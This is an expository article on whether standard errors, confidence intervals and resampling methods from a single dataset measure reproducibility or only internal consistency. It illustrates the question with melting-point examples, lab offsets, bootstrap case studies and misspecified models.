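# Do uncertainty estimates from a single dataset measure reproducibility or only internal consistency?

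## What would it mean for one dataset to measure reproducibility?

Researchers usually publish a result with a measure of its uncertainty, such as the margin of error in an opinion poll, the plus-or-minus on a physical constant, or the confidence interval in a drug trial. Analysts compute these figures from a single dataset, but readers tend to take them as rough estimates of how much the result would change if someone repeated the study. Can one dataset show that, or can it only show how well a conclusion fits the data it came from?

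### What the analyst computes

Suppose a laboratory measures a compound's melting point 100 times. The readings differ a little, and the laboratory uses their average as an *estimate* of the unknown true melting point. To attach an uncertainty to the estimate, the analyst needs a *statistical model*, which describes in terms of probability how data like these could arise. A common model treats each reading as the true value plus a random error, where the errors are independent of one another and follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve. The *standard deviation* measures the typical size of those errors. Suppose the analyst takes it to be 1 degree because that is the figure in the thermometer's manual.

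The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of the estimate over repetitions of the study. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Here the standard error is 1/√100, or 0.1. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, or ±0.196. If the laboratory repeated the whole exercise many times and the model was right, about 95% of the intervals produced this way would contain the true value. That proportion is called the *coverage*.

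Bayesian statisticians start with a probability distribution (the prior) that describes what they know about the melting point before the measurement, then use the readings to update it to a *posterior distribution*. If they start with almost no information, the posterior in this example is a bell curve centered on the average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its central 95% is again the average plus or minus 0.196.

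The definitions of standard error and coverage refer to repetitions of the study, but the laboratory took its 100 readings only once. The repetitions exist only in the model. The definition of a Bayesian posterior doesn't require repetitions, but the posterior depends on the same model.

### Real repetitions and simulated ones

Liu and Meng (2015) treat this substitution as central to statistical inference in *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?* They compare the statistician to a doctor choosing a treatment, who can look up how it worked on other patients. The statistician usually has only one dataset and must create the comparison cases from it. To do this, the statistician assumes that the data follow a pattern, estimates the pattern from the data, and generates artificial datasets from the estimated pattern. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed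 data, is one way to do this. The statistician can then see how much the estimate varies across the artificial datasets.

Their toy example is to predict the tenth pixel in a row from the first nine, of which four are blue, three green and two orange. One could treat each pixel as an independent draw with chances of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, but that loses the visible pairing of colours. Taking blocks of four pixels as the repeating unit keeps the pairs, but within the simulated blocks an orange pair always follows a blue pair. That may be a real regularity or an accident, and one can't tell which from the nine pixels because the orange pair occurs only once in them.

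Whatever unit the analyst picks, the method assumes that the pattern in the observed data persists beyond them, to the tenth pixel or the next experiment. Liu and Meng call this assumption untestable. Their gold standard is to repeat the experiment and see whether the conclusions agree. If the simulated datasets closely match those from genuine repetitions, a statistical uncertainty estimate is informative about reproducibility. Otherwise, it is "only an internal consistency check", which bears on whether the conclusion is reasonable given the current data but not on whether it generalises.

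Liu and Meng hold that the statistical modelling has failed when assessments from simulated repetitions diverge from those from real ones. A single mismatch is weak evidence of failure because estimates differ by chance, so the divergence has to appear in how estimates vary over repetitions. The model does not have to be a true account of how the data came about. Liu and Meng compare the task to copying the Mona Lisa, for which a camera and a printer are mostly enough. But the simulated repetitions must vary as real ones would. A model can therefore describe one laboratory's readings perfectly and still fail if its user wanted to know about other laboratories.

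### What a repetition changes

Nobody can repeat a study in every respect. In *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, Buzbas and Devezer (2026) define an exact replication as an experiment that differs from the original only in its random and independent sample. They regard such experiments as the exception. In practice, a repetition may also differ in its participant pool, experimenters, equipment, procedures, time, and place.

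In 2020 the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed the resampling account, a definition of replication built on this fact. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) describes the account using four kinds of study component: the units (people, animals, specimens), the treatments, the observations (the operations that measure the outcome) and the setting. Researchers either sample a component from a wider population, which makes it a random factor, or choose it by design, which makes it a fixed factor. Replicating a study means sampling its random factors again from the same population while keeping its fixed factors the same. This tests the finding's reliability, that is, whether it would recur with high frequency under resampling. A study that samples from a different population or changes a fixed factor is what Machery calls an *extension*, and it tests how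 widely the finding holds.

Suppose 200 students at one university study the same 20 words in a memory experiment. A repetition could use new students but keep the words, or it could also change the words or the university. The result may reproduce well with new students but much less well with new words, and a standard error based only on variation among the 200 students accounts only for the choice of students. Calling a result "reproducible" is therefore incomplete without saying what the repetition changes and what it keeps the same.

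Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that Machery's account is too restrictive about what one may generalise from a replication, and that it is mistaken about how random sampling relates to generalisation. The objection matters in practice because researchers rarely draw laboratories or word lists at random; they use what is available. Alongi and colleagues loosen the account by treating replication and extension as two ends of a continuum, governed by how much the true effect differs between studies. They concede that in practice nobody can establish with certainty where a given pair of studies lies on it. Despite both points, researchers still need to name the components that change.

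Metrologists, who study measurement, already distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. In the international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a *repeatability condition of measurement* keeps the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location the same, with only a short time between measurements. A *reproducibility condition* involves different locations, operators and measuring systems. According to a note in the vocabulary, a specification should list which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical.

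### Usage

Other fields use the words differently. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, reserve "reproducible" for an analysis that somebody else can rerun with the original data and code, and "replication" for a new investigation with new data. They add that some fields use the terms in exactly the opposite sense. The replication handbook from FORRT, an open-science network, mentions computational science and economics as fields where the reversal occurs. Simkus, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reproducibility*, found no universally agreed definition and sorted the existing ones into five types:

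- Type A: the same data and the same analysis
- Type B: the same data and a different analysis
- Type C: new data from the same team in the same laboratory
- Type D: new data from a different team in a different laboratory
- Type E: new data with a different design or analysis

Here *reproducibility* means agreement between results when researchers repeat a study with new data. This covers types C to E but not rerunning code.

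The meaning of "internal replication" is also unsettled. Porte and McManus describe a usage in which it means further work on the original data, mostly by the original author and before publication. Liu and Meng use it to mean simulation from a model. Here, *internal replication* means any substitute for a new experiment that comes from an existing study. It includes *simulated replications*, the artificial datasets described above, and *built-in repetitions*, which are real repetitions within one study, such as separate days, batches or sites. An *external replication* collects new data independently of the original study.

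### One estimate, two kinds of error

A short equation makes it possible to calculate the gap between one study and the next:

estimate in study j = θ + b_j + e_j

The true value is θ. The offset b_j comes from the conditions of study j, such as its thermometer, its staff, its batch of chemicals and the week it ran. The within-study error e_j comes from the limited number of observations. Taking more observations shrinks e_j but not b_j, because every observation in the study shares the same offset.

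The decomposition is standard. The basic model in ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* consists of a general mean, a laboratory component of bias and an error term. In biology, Souto-Maior's *Extraordinarily corrupt or statistically commonplace?* expresses the same idea as a regression in which all observations from one replicate of an experiment share an error specific to that replicate. The usual formula for the standard error depends on that shared error being zero, which Souto-Maior considers usually wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an experiment on gene activity in populations bred for short or long sleep, some trends over the generations ran in opposite directions in two replicates weeks apart.

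A dataset of 100 readings contains 100 individual errors, and their scatter shows how much an average of 100 readings would vary. So one dataset can reveal the typical size of e_j. But it contains only one draw of b_j, the laboratory's offset, and it reveals only the sum θ + b_j, not b_j itself. A compound that melts at 80.0 degrees, measured in a laboratory whose thermometer reads 0.5 degrees too high, produces readings with exactly the same distribution as a compound that melts at 80.5 degrees in a laboratory with no offset, so no test on the readings alone can distinguish the two cases.

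The size of the offsets can only be measured by actually repeating studies. Stahel (2025), in *Replicability*, considers it clear from experience that measurements of every type vary less within a study than between studies. He adds that comparisons between laboratories in chemistry and metrology often find variation that nobody can explain. He bases this on general experience and gives no figures.

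An error common to all laboratories, such as a faulty reference standard, does not contribute to the differences between their offsets, so the laboratories would agree on the wrong melting point. A result can therefore be reproducible without being true. Alongi and colleagues make the same point about replication studies, where agreement between two estimates does not show whether both captured a real effect or both repeated the same error.

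### Three cases

In each of three cases, the analyst assumes that the 100 readings have a standard deviation of 1 and reports a standard error of 0.1 with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.196. In case A, the model is right. In case B, the readings actually have a standard deviation of 5. In case C, the readings have a standard deviation of 1, as assumed, but each laboratory has its own offset, and the offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5.

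| Case | Standard deviation of a reading | Standard deviation of laboratory offsets | Reported standard error | Actual standard deviation of estimates across laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |

Cases B and C do nearly equal damage, but an analyst who checks the readings will see a problem only in case B, because the readings scatter far more than the model predicts in case B and are consistent with the model in case C.

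In case C, the errors are independent, so their variances (squared standard deviations) add. The offsets contribute 0.5² = 0.25 and the within-study errors 0.1² = 0.01, giving a total variance of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.51. Estimates from different laboratories therefore vary about five times as much as any one laboratory reports, and each laboratory's 95% interval contains the true melting point only about 30% of the time.

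Now let a second laboratory measure the same compound with the same care. Each estimate has a variance of 0.26, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The second estimate falls inside the first laboratory's interval only if the difference is smaller than 0.196, or 0.27 standard deviations, and that happens about 21% of the time. (Even in case A the figure is about 83%, not 95%, because the first estimate is itself uncertain.)

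Taking more readings makes the mismatch worse. With 10,000 readings per laboratory, the standard error drops to 0.01 and the interval narrows to roughly plus or minus 0.02, but the estimates still vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second laboratory's estimate then falls inside the first laboratory's interval about 2% of the time.

If the first laboratory instead repeats its own measurement, with 100 new readings and the same offset, the offset cancels from the comparison and the new estimate falls inside the old interval about 83% of the time, as in case A. The interval of plus or minus 0.196 is therefore a good guide to whether the result will reproduce with new readings, but a poor guide to whether it will reproduce in new laboratories. A Bayesian analyst who suspects an offset can add b_j to the model, which widens the posterior standard deviation for the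 melting point from 0.1 to 0.51. The analyst has to take the offset's standard deviation of 0.5 from other laboratories or guess it, because the 100 readings cannot supply it.

Even results from two laboratories provide rather little information about the size of the offsets. Stahel points out that an estimate of between-study variation from one original study and one replication rests on a single difference, and calls such an estimate useless. In case C, an estimate from two laboratories has about a 22% chance of putting the standard deviation of the offsets below 0.1, a fifth of its true value.

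A worked example by Alongi and colleagues shows the same difficulty in a Bayesian analysis. It covers two research topics, each with two studies of 25 observations. The study averages were 1.0 and −0.11 in the first topic, and 0.79 and 0.39 in the second. Before any data, the expected standard deviation between studies was 0.57, with an uncertainty of 0.30. After the data, it was 0.60 for the first topic and 0.49 for the second, with uncertainties of 0.26 and 0.24. With only two studies per topic, the estimates hardly changed from the starting assumption, even though the first pair disagreed far more than the second.

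A long series of repetitions would do better, provided that each reports its estimate and standard error. Many replication projects reduce each study to a verdict of "replicated" or "not replicated". Buzbas and Devezer consider the case where each experiment gives one such verdict and success rates vary independently between experiments. They prove that the number of successes then has the same distribution whether the rates are all equal or differ widely. The verdicts therefore contain no information about how much the experiments differ, however many are collected.

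## How are replications made from data already in hand?

The standard ways to make replications from a single dataset are the jackknife, the bootstrap, the parametric bootstrap and cross-validation, and all four can be worked by hand on a small dataset. Suppose a laboratory has taken five melting-point readings of 77, 79, 80, 81 and 83 degrees, which average 80. This time the analyst doesn't know the standard deviation of a reading and has to estimate it from the five values. The squared deviations from the average add up to 20. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 5, so the textbook standard error of the average is √(5/5), or 1.0 degree.

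### Four methods on five readings

The *jackknife* leaves out one reading at a time and recomputes the estimate from the rest. Maurice Quenouille devised it in 1949 to measure bias, and John Tukey turned it into a standard error in 1958. Here the five leave-one-out averages are 80.75, 80.25, 80, 79.75 and 79.25. They lie much closer together than averages from new datasets would, because any two share three of their four readings. To correct for this, the jackknife formula adds up the squared deviations of the five averages from their mean (1.25), multiplies by (n − 1)/n, which is 4/5, and takes the square root. The result is 1.0, the same as the textbook figure. The two figures always agree for an average, as Efron and Gong (1983) note in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, but the jackknife also works for many estimates that have no textbook formula.

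Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the *bootstrap*, which creates whole datasets of the original size. The analyst picks one of the five readings at random, writes it down, puts it back, and repeats this until there are five. Some readings will appear twice or more and others not at all. The analyst then computes the estimate on the new set and starts again. Six such redraws might look like this:

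| Redraw | Readings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79, 83, 79, 80, 81 | 80.4 | 80 |
| 2 | 77, 77, 80, 83, 79 | 79.2 | 79 |
| 3 | 81, 83, 80, 83, 81 | 81.6 | 81 |
| 4 | 80, 77, 81, 79, 77 | 78.8 | 79 |
| 5 | 83, 80, 79, 80, 83 | 81.0 | 80 |
| 6 | 79, 81, 77, 81, 80 | 79.6 | 80 |

The standard deviation of the six averages, 1.09, is the bootstrap standard error. Six redraws are far too few for a stable answer, so in practice a computer makes hundreds or thousands. Five readings have 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely redraws, and the standard deviation of the average over all of them is 0.89. This is below 1.0 because the bootstrap in effect divides the squared deviations by 5 instead of 4, a difference that becomes negligible in large datasets.

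The median shows why the bootstrap is useful. Its bootstrap standard error, over all 3,125 redraws, is 1.25. The jackknife gives only 0.89, because leaving out one reading always gives a median of 79.5, 80 or 80.5. Efron proved that the jackknife is a linear approximation to the bootstrap, meaning that it treats the estimate as changing linearly with each observation's weight. This approximation is exact for an average but, according to Efron and Gong, very poor for a median.

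In a *parametric bootstrap*, the analyst first fits a model and then draws from the model. For the melting point, this could be a normal curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. A simulated dataset might now contain 78.3 or 84.9, values that the laboratory never recorded. If the curve has the right shape, this uses the data more efficiently, and if it doesn't, the simulated datasets inherit the mistake. Many textbook standard errors are parametric bootstraps for which somebody has worked out the answer algebraically, so no simulation is needed. Boos, in *Introduction to the Bootstrap World*, lists *p*-values among the uses of the method. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, so here the analyst simulates from a model without the effect.)

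*Cross-validation* instead estimates how well a rule fitted to the data would predict a new observation. The analyst leaves out each reading in turn, fits the rule to the others, predicts the missing reading and records the error. If the rule is "predict the average", the errors are −3.75, −1.25, 0, 1.25 and 3.75, and the average squared error is 6.25. If the analyst measured the errors from the average of all five readings, the average squared error would be only 4, because each reading would help determine its own prediction.

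Efron and Gong tested cross-validation on simulated datasets of 14 cases, each with a rule for sorting cases into two groups. The rule's error rate on its own data was on average about 10 percentage points too low, and the average cross-validation estimate of this shortfall was 9 points. But in the ten datasets they list, the estimates did not correlate with the actual shortfalls, so cross-validation was a poor guide to the shortfall in a particular dataset.

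| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | Which observation is missing | All the other observations |
| Bootstrap | Which observations appear, and how often | The set of observed values and the sample size |
| Parametric bootstrap | Every value | The fitted model and the sample size |
| Cross-validation | Which observations fit the rule and which test it | The observed values |

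The laboratory's offset also stays the same under all four methods, because every redrawn or simulated reading inherits it.

Even with a single method, the analyst has to choose what to hold fixed. Suppose 50 patients receive different doses of a drug and the analyst fits a line relating dose to blood pressure. The analyst can redraw whole patients, each with their own dose and blood pressure, which imitates a study in which the doses vary too. Or the analyst can keep the 50 doses and redraw only the deviations from the fitted line, which imitates a study that gives the same doses again. Efron and Gong report that the two versions agree in large samples but can differ a lot in small ones. They prefer to redraw whole patients when the fitted line might have the wrong shape, because that answer is trustworthy even if it does.

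### Choosing the repeating unit

All of these methods need something in the data that repeats. In the melting-point example, it is the single reading, and the usual bootstrap assumes that the readings are independent. Liu and Meng give an example of nine pixels that aren't independent: blue, blue, orange, orange, green, green, blue, blue, green.

If the analyst redraws single pixels, two neighbours have the same colour only 36% of the time, and all four pairs match in fewer than 2% of the simulated sequences. Redrawing pairs keeps the paired structure in every sequence, and the three kinds of pair can form 243 different sequences of ten pixels. With blocks of four, the two available blocks (blue-blue-orange-orange and green-green-blue-blue) can form only eight sequences. In all eight, orange appears only after blue, a pattern that may be an accident of the original data.

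Liu and Meng describe the choice of unit size as a trade-off between descriptive power and robustness. With a larger unit, an analyst can describe more of the structure in the data but has fewer copies of the unit, so more of that structure may be accidental. With a long sequence, the analyst could estimate the pattern from some blocks and check it on the rest, but two blocks are too few for that.

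The *block bootstrap* applies the same idea to data recorded over time. To find the standard error of an average temperature from 1,000 daily records, an analyst might redraw 50 blocks of 20 consecutive days and join them together. This keeps the resemblance between neighbouring days, except where two blocks meet. Short blocks break up that resemblance too often, while long ones leave too few blocks to redraw. In theory, the blocks should lengthen more slowly than the series, so that their number also grows.

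The *cluster bootstrap* redraws whole groups. Suppose 100 pupils come from ten classes of ten, and the test scores of classmates have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be for 100 unrelated pupils. An analyst who redraws pupils one at a time gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of about 1.7. Redrawing classes puts this right, on average, but the analyst now has ten units instead of 100, and the standard error itself becomes less certain. (Cross-validation has a similar variant, which leaves out whole sites.)

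Biologists must choose what to resample when they reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA. They often join hundreds or thousands of stretches of the genome into one long alignment and resample single positions from it. Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, warn that this can give overly confident support to wrong trees, because the stretches reflect different evolutionary histories and the standard bootstrap ignores those differences.

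Sometimes the arrangement of the data matters. *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics* (Diaconis and Efron, 1983) describes a contour map of acid rain based on 2,000 measurements from nine weather stations. Barry Eynon and Paul Switzer resampled the measurements in a way that preserved the geographic relations among the stations, and drew a new map each time. The contours moved so much that corridors of low acidity on the original map became islands on others. The new maps show how the contours might change with other rainfall at these nine stations, but not how they would change with stations elsewhere.

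### When simulated replications match new ones

Theory guarantees that redrawing from the data matches drawing a new sample if the observations are independent random draws from the population the analyst wants to describe and a repetition would sample in the same way. As the sample grows, the proportions in the data approach those in the population, so redrawing from the data becomes more like drawing from the population.

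Diaconis and Efron chose an example in which they could check this directly. In 1973 there were 82 law schools in the United States. In a sample of 15, the correlation between entering students' average admission-test score and average undergraduate grade was .776. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the 15 schools. They also drew a million real samples of 15 from all 82 schools, which a researcher with only one sample can't do. Finally, they applied the standard formula, which assumes that the data follow a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution.

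| Source of the repetitions | Range of the central 68% of correlations | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap from one sample of 15 schools | .654 to .908 | .254 |
| Real samples from all 82 schools | .606 to .876 | .270 |
| Bell-shaped model fitted to the sample | not given | .226 |

The bootstrap came within 6% of the true width using a single sample. Its range sits higher than the true range because it follows the sample's correlation of .776, which is above the correlation of .761 across all 82 schools. In general, redrawing from a sample can show how much new estimates will vary, but not what value they will vary around.

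Diaconis and Efron say that the close match in width is no accident, and cite theoretical work by several groups showing that it usually holds for the correlation and for a wide range of other statistics. The bootstrap works well on average, but not for every sample. If the 15 schools had happened to lie on a perfectly straight line, every bootstrap sample would have lain on it too, and the estimated uncertainty would have been almost zero. The analyst can't know in advance which samples will give misleading results like this.

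Two further limits apply even with perfect random sampling. First, the guarantee is for large samples. With five readings from a normal curve, an interval of 1.96 textbook standard errors either side of the average contains the true value about 88% of the time, not 95%, because the standard error is itself a rough estimate. Student's *t* distribution corrects for this by widening the interval to 2.78 standard errors either side. Second, the theory does not cover some statistics, such as the largest reading. In the melting-point data, 67% of bootstrap samples have a maximum of exactly 83, which is nothing like how the maximum would vary in new data.

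Random assignment can take the place of random sampling if the analyst draws conclusions only about the people or things in the study. Suppose eight patients volunteer for a trial and a lottery decides which four get the drug. The volunteers aren't a random sample of any population, but the lottery had 70 equally likely outcomes. If the analyst assumes that the drug changes every patient's result by the same amount, they can work out what the trial would have found under each of the 70 assignments. Without that assumption, the usual standard error is, if anything, too large on average. This approach is called randomization inference, and Liu and Meng describe it as a rare instance in which the randomness in the model corresponds to a physical act. A repetition here means holding the lottery again for the same eight patients in the same state, which is seldom possible.

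In both situations, the conditions of the study have to stay the same. Drawing 15 law schools at random accounts for the choice of schools, but not for a change in the admission test the following year.

### What a sound interval predicts about a repeat

Where these conditions hold, an interval from one dataset measures reproducibility and gives testable predictions. In case A, where the melting-point laboratory's model is right, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval is plus or minus 0.196. The difference between this estimate and one from a second study of the same size has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. The second estimate falls inside the first interval if the two differ by less than 0.196, or 1.39 standard deviations, which has a probability of 83.4% under a normal curve.

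An interval meant to contain the next estimate 95% of the time, called a *prediction interval*, has to be wider than the confidence interval by a factor of √2. Here it extends 0.277 degrees on either side. The confidence interval allows only for the error in the first estimate, because its target, the true melting point, is fixed, while the prediction interval also has to allow for the error in the next estimate.

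Many scientists overlook this difference. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, describes an internet study of researchers who had published in leading journals of psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine. Respondents saw an average with its 95% interval and marked where the averages from ten repeats might plausibly fall. Most of them, and probably a large majority, seemed to believe that a 95% interval captures about 95% of repeat averages. They therefore expected 5% to fall outside, when the correct figure is 16.6%. Lakens (2016) makes the same correction and adds that the corresponding capture rate, about 83%, is a long-run average. The rate for a single interval depends on which interval the first study happened to produce. According to Cumming, the median interval captures about 90% of repeat averages, but an interval that misses the true value captures fewer than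 half.

The capture rate also depends on the size of the repeat. If the second study is much larger than the first, its estimate lies close to the true value and the rate approaches 95%. If it is smaller, the rate drops. The table below gives the rate for four sizes, followed by the chance that a result with a *p*-value of exactly 0.05 will be statistically significant again, in the same direction and at the same level.

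| Size of the repeat compared with the original | Repeat estimate inside the first 95% interval | Significant again after *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 62% | 19% |
| The same | 83% | 50% |
| Four times | 92% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 95% | 97.5% |

Steven Goodman published the 50% figure in 1992. A result with *p* = 0.05 lies on the threshold of significance, 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the analyst has no other information about the effect, the best prediction for the next estimate is the same value, so the next estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. The other figures in the column follow from a formula in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence* (Senn, 2002), which extends Goodman's calculation to repeats of different sizes. Journals' preference for significant results usually makes the chance of replication lower than these figures.

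Goodman argued that this low probability shows that *p*-values overstate the evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Senn accepts the calculation but rejects the conclusion. He argues that an inference is about the state of the world and should not depend on the size chosen for the next trial. He also thinks the low probability is desirable. If one low *p*-value made another very likely, an expected result would be worth almost as much as one actually obtained. A long series of trials in which half were significant at the 5% level would also be convincing evidence that a treatment worked.

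The chance of replication therefore depends on what counts as replication. After a result at *p* = 0.05, a repeat of the same size has a 92% chance of finding an effect in the same direction but a 50% chance of reaching significance. The psychologist Peter Killeen proposed replacing the *p*-value with the probability of an effect in the same direction, and for a time the editor of *Psychological Science* asked authors to report it. Both figures come from the same prediction for the next estimate, so neither is more correct. The chance of significance is lower because the repeat has to reach a threshold that the first result only just reached, while an effect in the same direction can be any size.

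All these percentages are based on the assumption that the second study differs from the first only in its random sample. Cumming states this assumption and adds that repeats probably vary more in practice. The 83% is therefore best treated as a benchmark. When researchers repeat their studies, a much lower capture rate among equally large repeats is a sign that something other than sampling has changed.

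### Using resampling to estimate replicability

Some researchers have used resampling more ambitiously, to estimate whether a particular finding would replicate. In educational research, Reinhardt's *Estimating Result Replicability Using Double Cross-Validation and Bootstrap Methods* recommended both methods and demonstrated them on a dataset of 25 subjects with three predictors and one outcome. In double cross-validation, the researcher splits the sample in two, fits a prediction equation to each half, and tests each equation on the other half. Reinhardt concluded that the advantages of either method far outweigh its shortcomings.

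The argument against using *p*-values for this purpose is sound, since a *p*-value is not the probability that a result will replicate. But both halves of a split sample come from the same study, with the same teachers, tests and term. If the two equations disagree, the researcher has good reason to doubt the finding. Agreement is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the finding doesn't depend on how the 25 subjects were split.

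Evolutionary biologists have tested how well the bootstrap measures repeatability. Joseph Felsenstein brought the method to their field in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies* (1985). The data are a table with a row for each species and a column for each characteristic, such as a position in a gene. The biologist keeps all the species, makes many new tables by drawing columns at random with replacement, and builds an evolutionary tree from each table. The bootstrap proportion for a group of species is the percentage of these trees that contain it.

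Hillis and Bull (1993), in *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*, compared bootstrap proportions with how often new samples of characteristics yielded the same group. They used computer simulations and a family tree that researchers had produced in the laboratory. The proportions were right on average, but for a single dataset they were so imprecise that Hillis and Bull judged them "virtually useless as a measure of repeatability", except when the real probability of finding the group again was close to one.

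A method can be right on average and still be of little use. As a simplified example, suppose the evidence for a group is evenly balanced, so that half of all new datasets would support it. Any one dataset will favor or oppose the group by chance, and datasets redrawn from it will tend to do the same. If support depends on whether a normally distributed average is above or below zero, the bootstrap proportion is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Its long-run average is 50%, which is correct, but if a biologist sees a proportion of 85%, it mostly reflects chance in that one sample.

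Making more redraws from the same data doesn't reduce the variation between datasets that Hillis and Bull found. Simmons and Norton (2014) report that biologists typically use between 100 and 1,000 redraws, and cite a calculation that a proportion of 95% needs 1,825 redraws to be precise to within one percentage point. That precision is only relative to the proportion that an infinite number of redraws from the same data would give.

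Hillis and Bull also tested how well the proportion indicates whether a group is real, and it did better on this test. Under favourable conditions, including moderate and equal rates of evolutionary change, groups with proportions of at least 70% were usually real at least 95% of the time. When rates were very high or very unequal, proportions above 50% overstated how likely groups were to be real. Efron and two colleagues later disputed the claim that the method is systematically cautious. *Weighted bootstrapping* summarises their analysis as showing that the method can err in either direction, depending on how the possible trees lie around the true one.

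In a more recent case, from brain imaging, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) studied how many people a study needs to find replicable links between brain measurements and behaviour. They treated a large dataset as the whole population, drew new samples from it with replacement, and counted how often a significant correlation was significant again. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, applied the procedure to random numbers, simulating 1,000 people with 1,225 brain connections each and a behavioural score unrelated to any of them. In truly new samples, 5% of the significant correlations would be significant again by chance. In samples of 1,000 redrawn from the simulated dataset, 63% were.

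The reason is the same as with the trees. In samples of 1,000, a correlation whose true value is zero has a variance of about 0.001. Redrawing adds another 0.001, which is the right amount of variation, but the redrawn correlations vary around the first sample's value instead of zero. The largest chance correlation was 0.11, and it stayed at about 0.11 in the redrawn samples. Goodman's argument explains the size of the bias. A chance correlation that only just reached significance reaches it again in half of the redrawn samples, and a stronger one does so more often, so the average across all the significant chance correlations is a little over 60%.

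When some of the effects were real, the procedure overstated the chance of finding them again if the original dataset was too small to detect them reliably, and slightly understated it if the dataset was large enough. A researcher would therefore have to know that the dataset was large enough before trusting the procedure's estimate that it was. Burns and colleagues found that this bias largely disappears if the redrawn samples are no bigger than about 10% of the full dataset.

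The published figures fit this account. At the same strict threshold, the 2022 analysis gave a 68% chance of detection when 3,928 people were redrawn from a dataset of that size, but about 1% when 4,000 people were drawn from a dataset of 32,572. Burns and colleagues conclude that such studies need tens of thousands of participants, not the thousands that the original analysis suggested. They add that their simulations cover only sampling variation.

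Other statisticians treat reproducibility as a prediction problem. For cases in which only the original experiment exists, Simkus and colleagues propose nonparametric predictive inference, which assumes that the next observation is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between the existing ones, including the open ends. The five melting-point readings leave six gaps, so the next reading has a one in six chance of being above 83. A bootstrap sample can never contain such a value. The method makes no assumption about where in a gap the reading will fall, so it can give some probabilities only as a range. For example, the probability that the next reading exceeds 82 is between one sixth and one third. Applied to a whole future dataset, the method gives a lower and an upper probability that a repeat of the experiment will lead to the same conclusion. This range conveys the uncertainty better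 than a single percentage, but the method still assumes that future readings are interchangeable with the five in hand, and readings from a laboratory with a different thermometer would not be.

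## What happens when the statistical model is wrong?

In case B, the melting-point laboratory assumes that its readings have a standard deviation of 1 degree when the real figure is 5. No choice of melting point makes that model correct. A model is *misspecified* if it does not contain the process that generated the data, and most models used in practice are misspecified in some way. An analyst can still fit a misspecified model and get an estimate, an interval and a posterior distribution. The question is what these results describe and how they would change if somebody repeated the study.

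### The pseudo-true value

As data accumulate, the estimate from a misspecified model usually approaches the value that brings the model closest to the real process, which statisticians call the *pseudo-true* value. They usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over readings from the real process, of the logarithm of the ratio of a reading's real probability to its probability under the model. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

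For a normal curve with a fixed standard deviation, the divergence is smallest when the curve is centered on the average of the real distribution. In case B that average is the melting point, so the pseudo-true value is also the true one, and the model is wrong only about the scatter. If the analyst instead used a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal curve, the pseudo-true value would be the median. With skewed readings the average and the median differ, so two analysts estimating the same melting point with these two models would converge on different numbers.

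The pseudo-true value can also depend on the study's design. Suppose the effect of a drug equals the square of the dose, but researchers fit a straight line. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 if they spread the doses evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 if they spread them evenly between 1 and 2. With enough patients, each study would produce a very narrow interval around its own slope. The statistician Andreas Buja lists this dependence among the consequences of treating a regression line as an approximation.

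Even two studies with the same pseudo-true value can contradict each other. In case B, the width of the posterior depends on the assumed standard deviation and the number of readings, but not on how much the readings actually scatter. With 100 readings, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, while estimates from new sets of the same size vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 readings, these fall to 0.01 and 0.05, so the posterior is still five times too narrow.

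### Intervals that ought to overlap

If no value of the parameter is true, an interval can't be judged by whether it contains the true value. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, regard any choice of pseudo-true value as somewhat arbitrary, because it carries hidden assumptions about the purpose of the analysis. They instead use the *overlap probability*, the chance that intervals from two independent datasets share at least one value.

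Valid 95% intervals from two independent datasets must overlap at least 90.25% of the time. Let η be the quantity that both intervals are meant to contain. Each interval contains η with a probability of at least 0.95, and the datasets are independent, so both contain it with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. The intervals overlap whenever both contain η.

The proof holds whether η is a true parameter, a pseudo-true value, a median or any other fixed feature of the process behind the data. So if a method's 95% intervals overlap less than 90.25% of the time, they contain each such feature less than 95% of the time.

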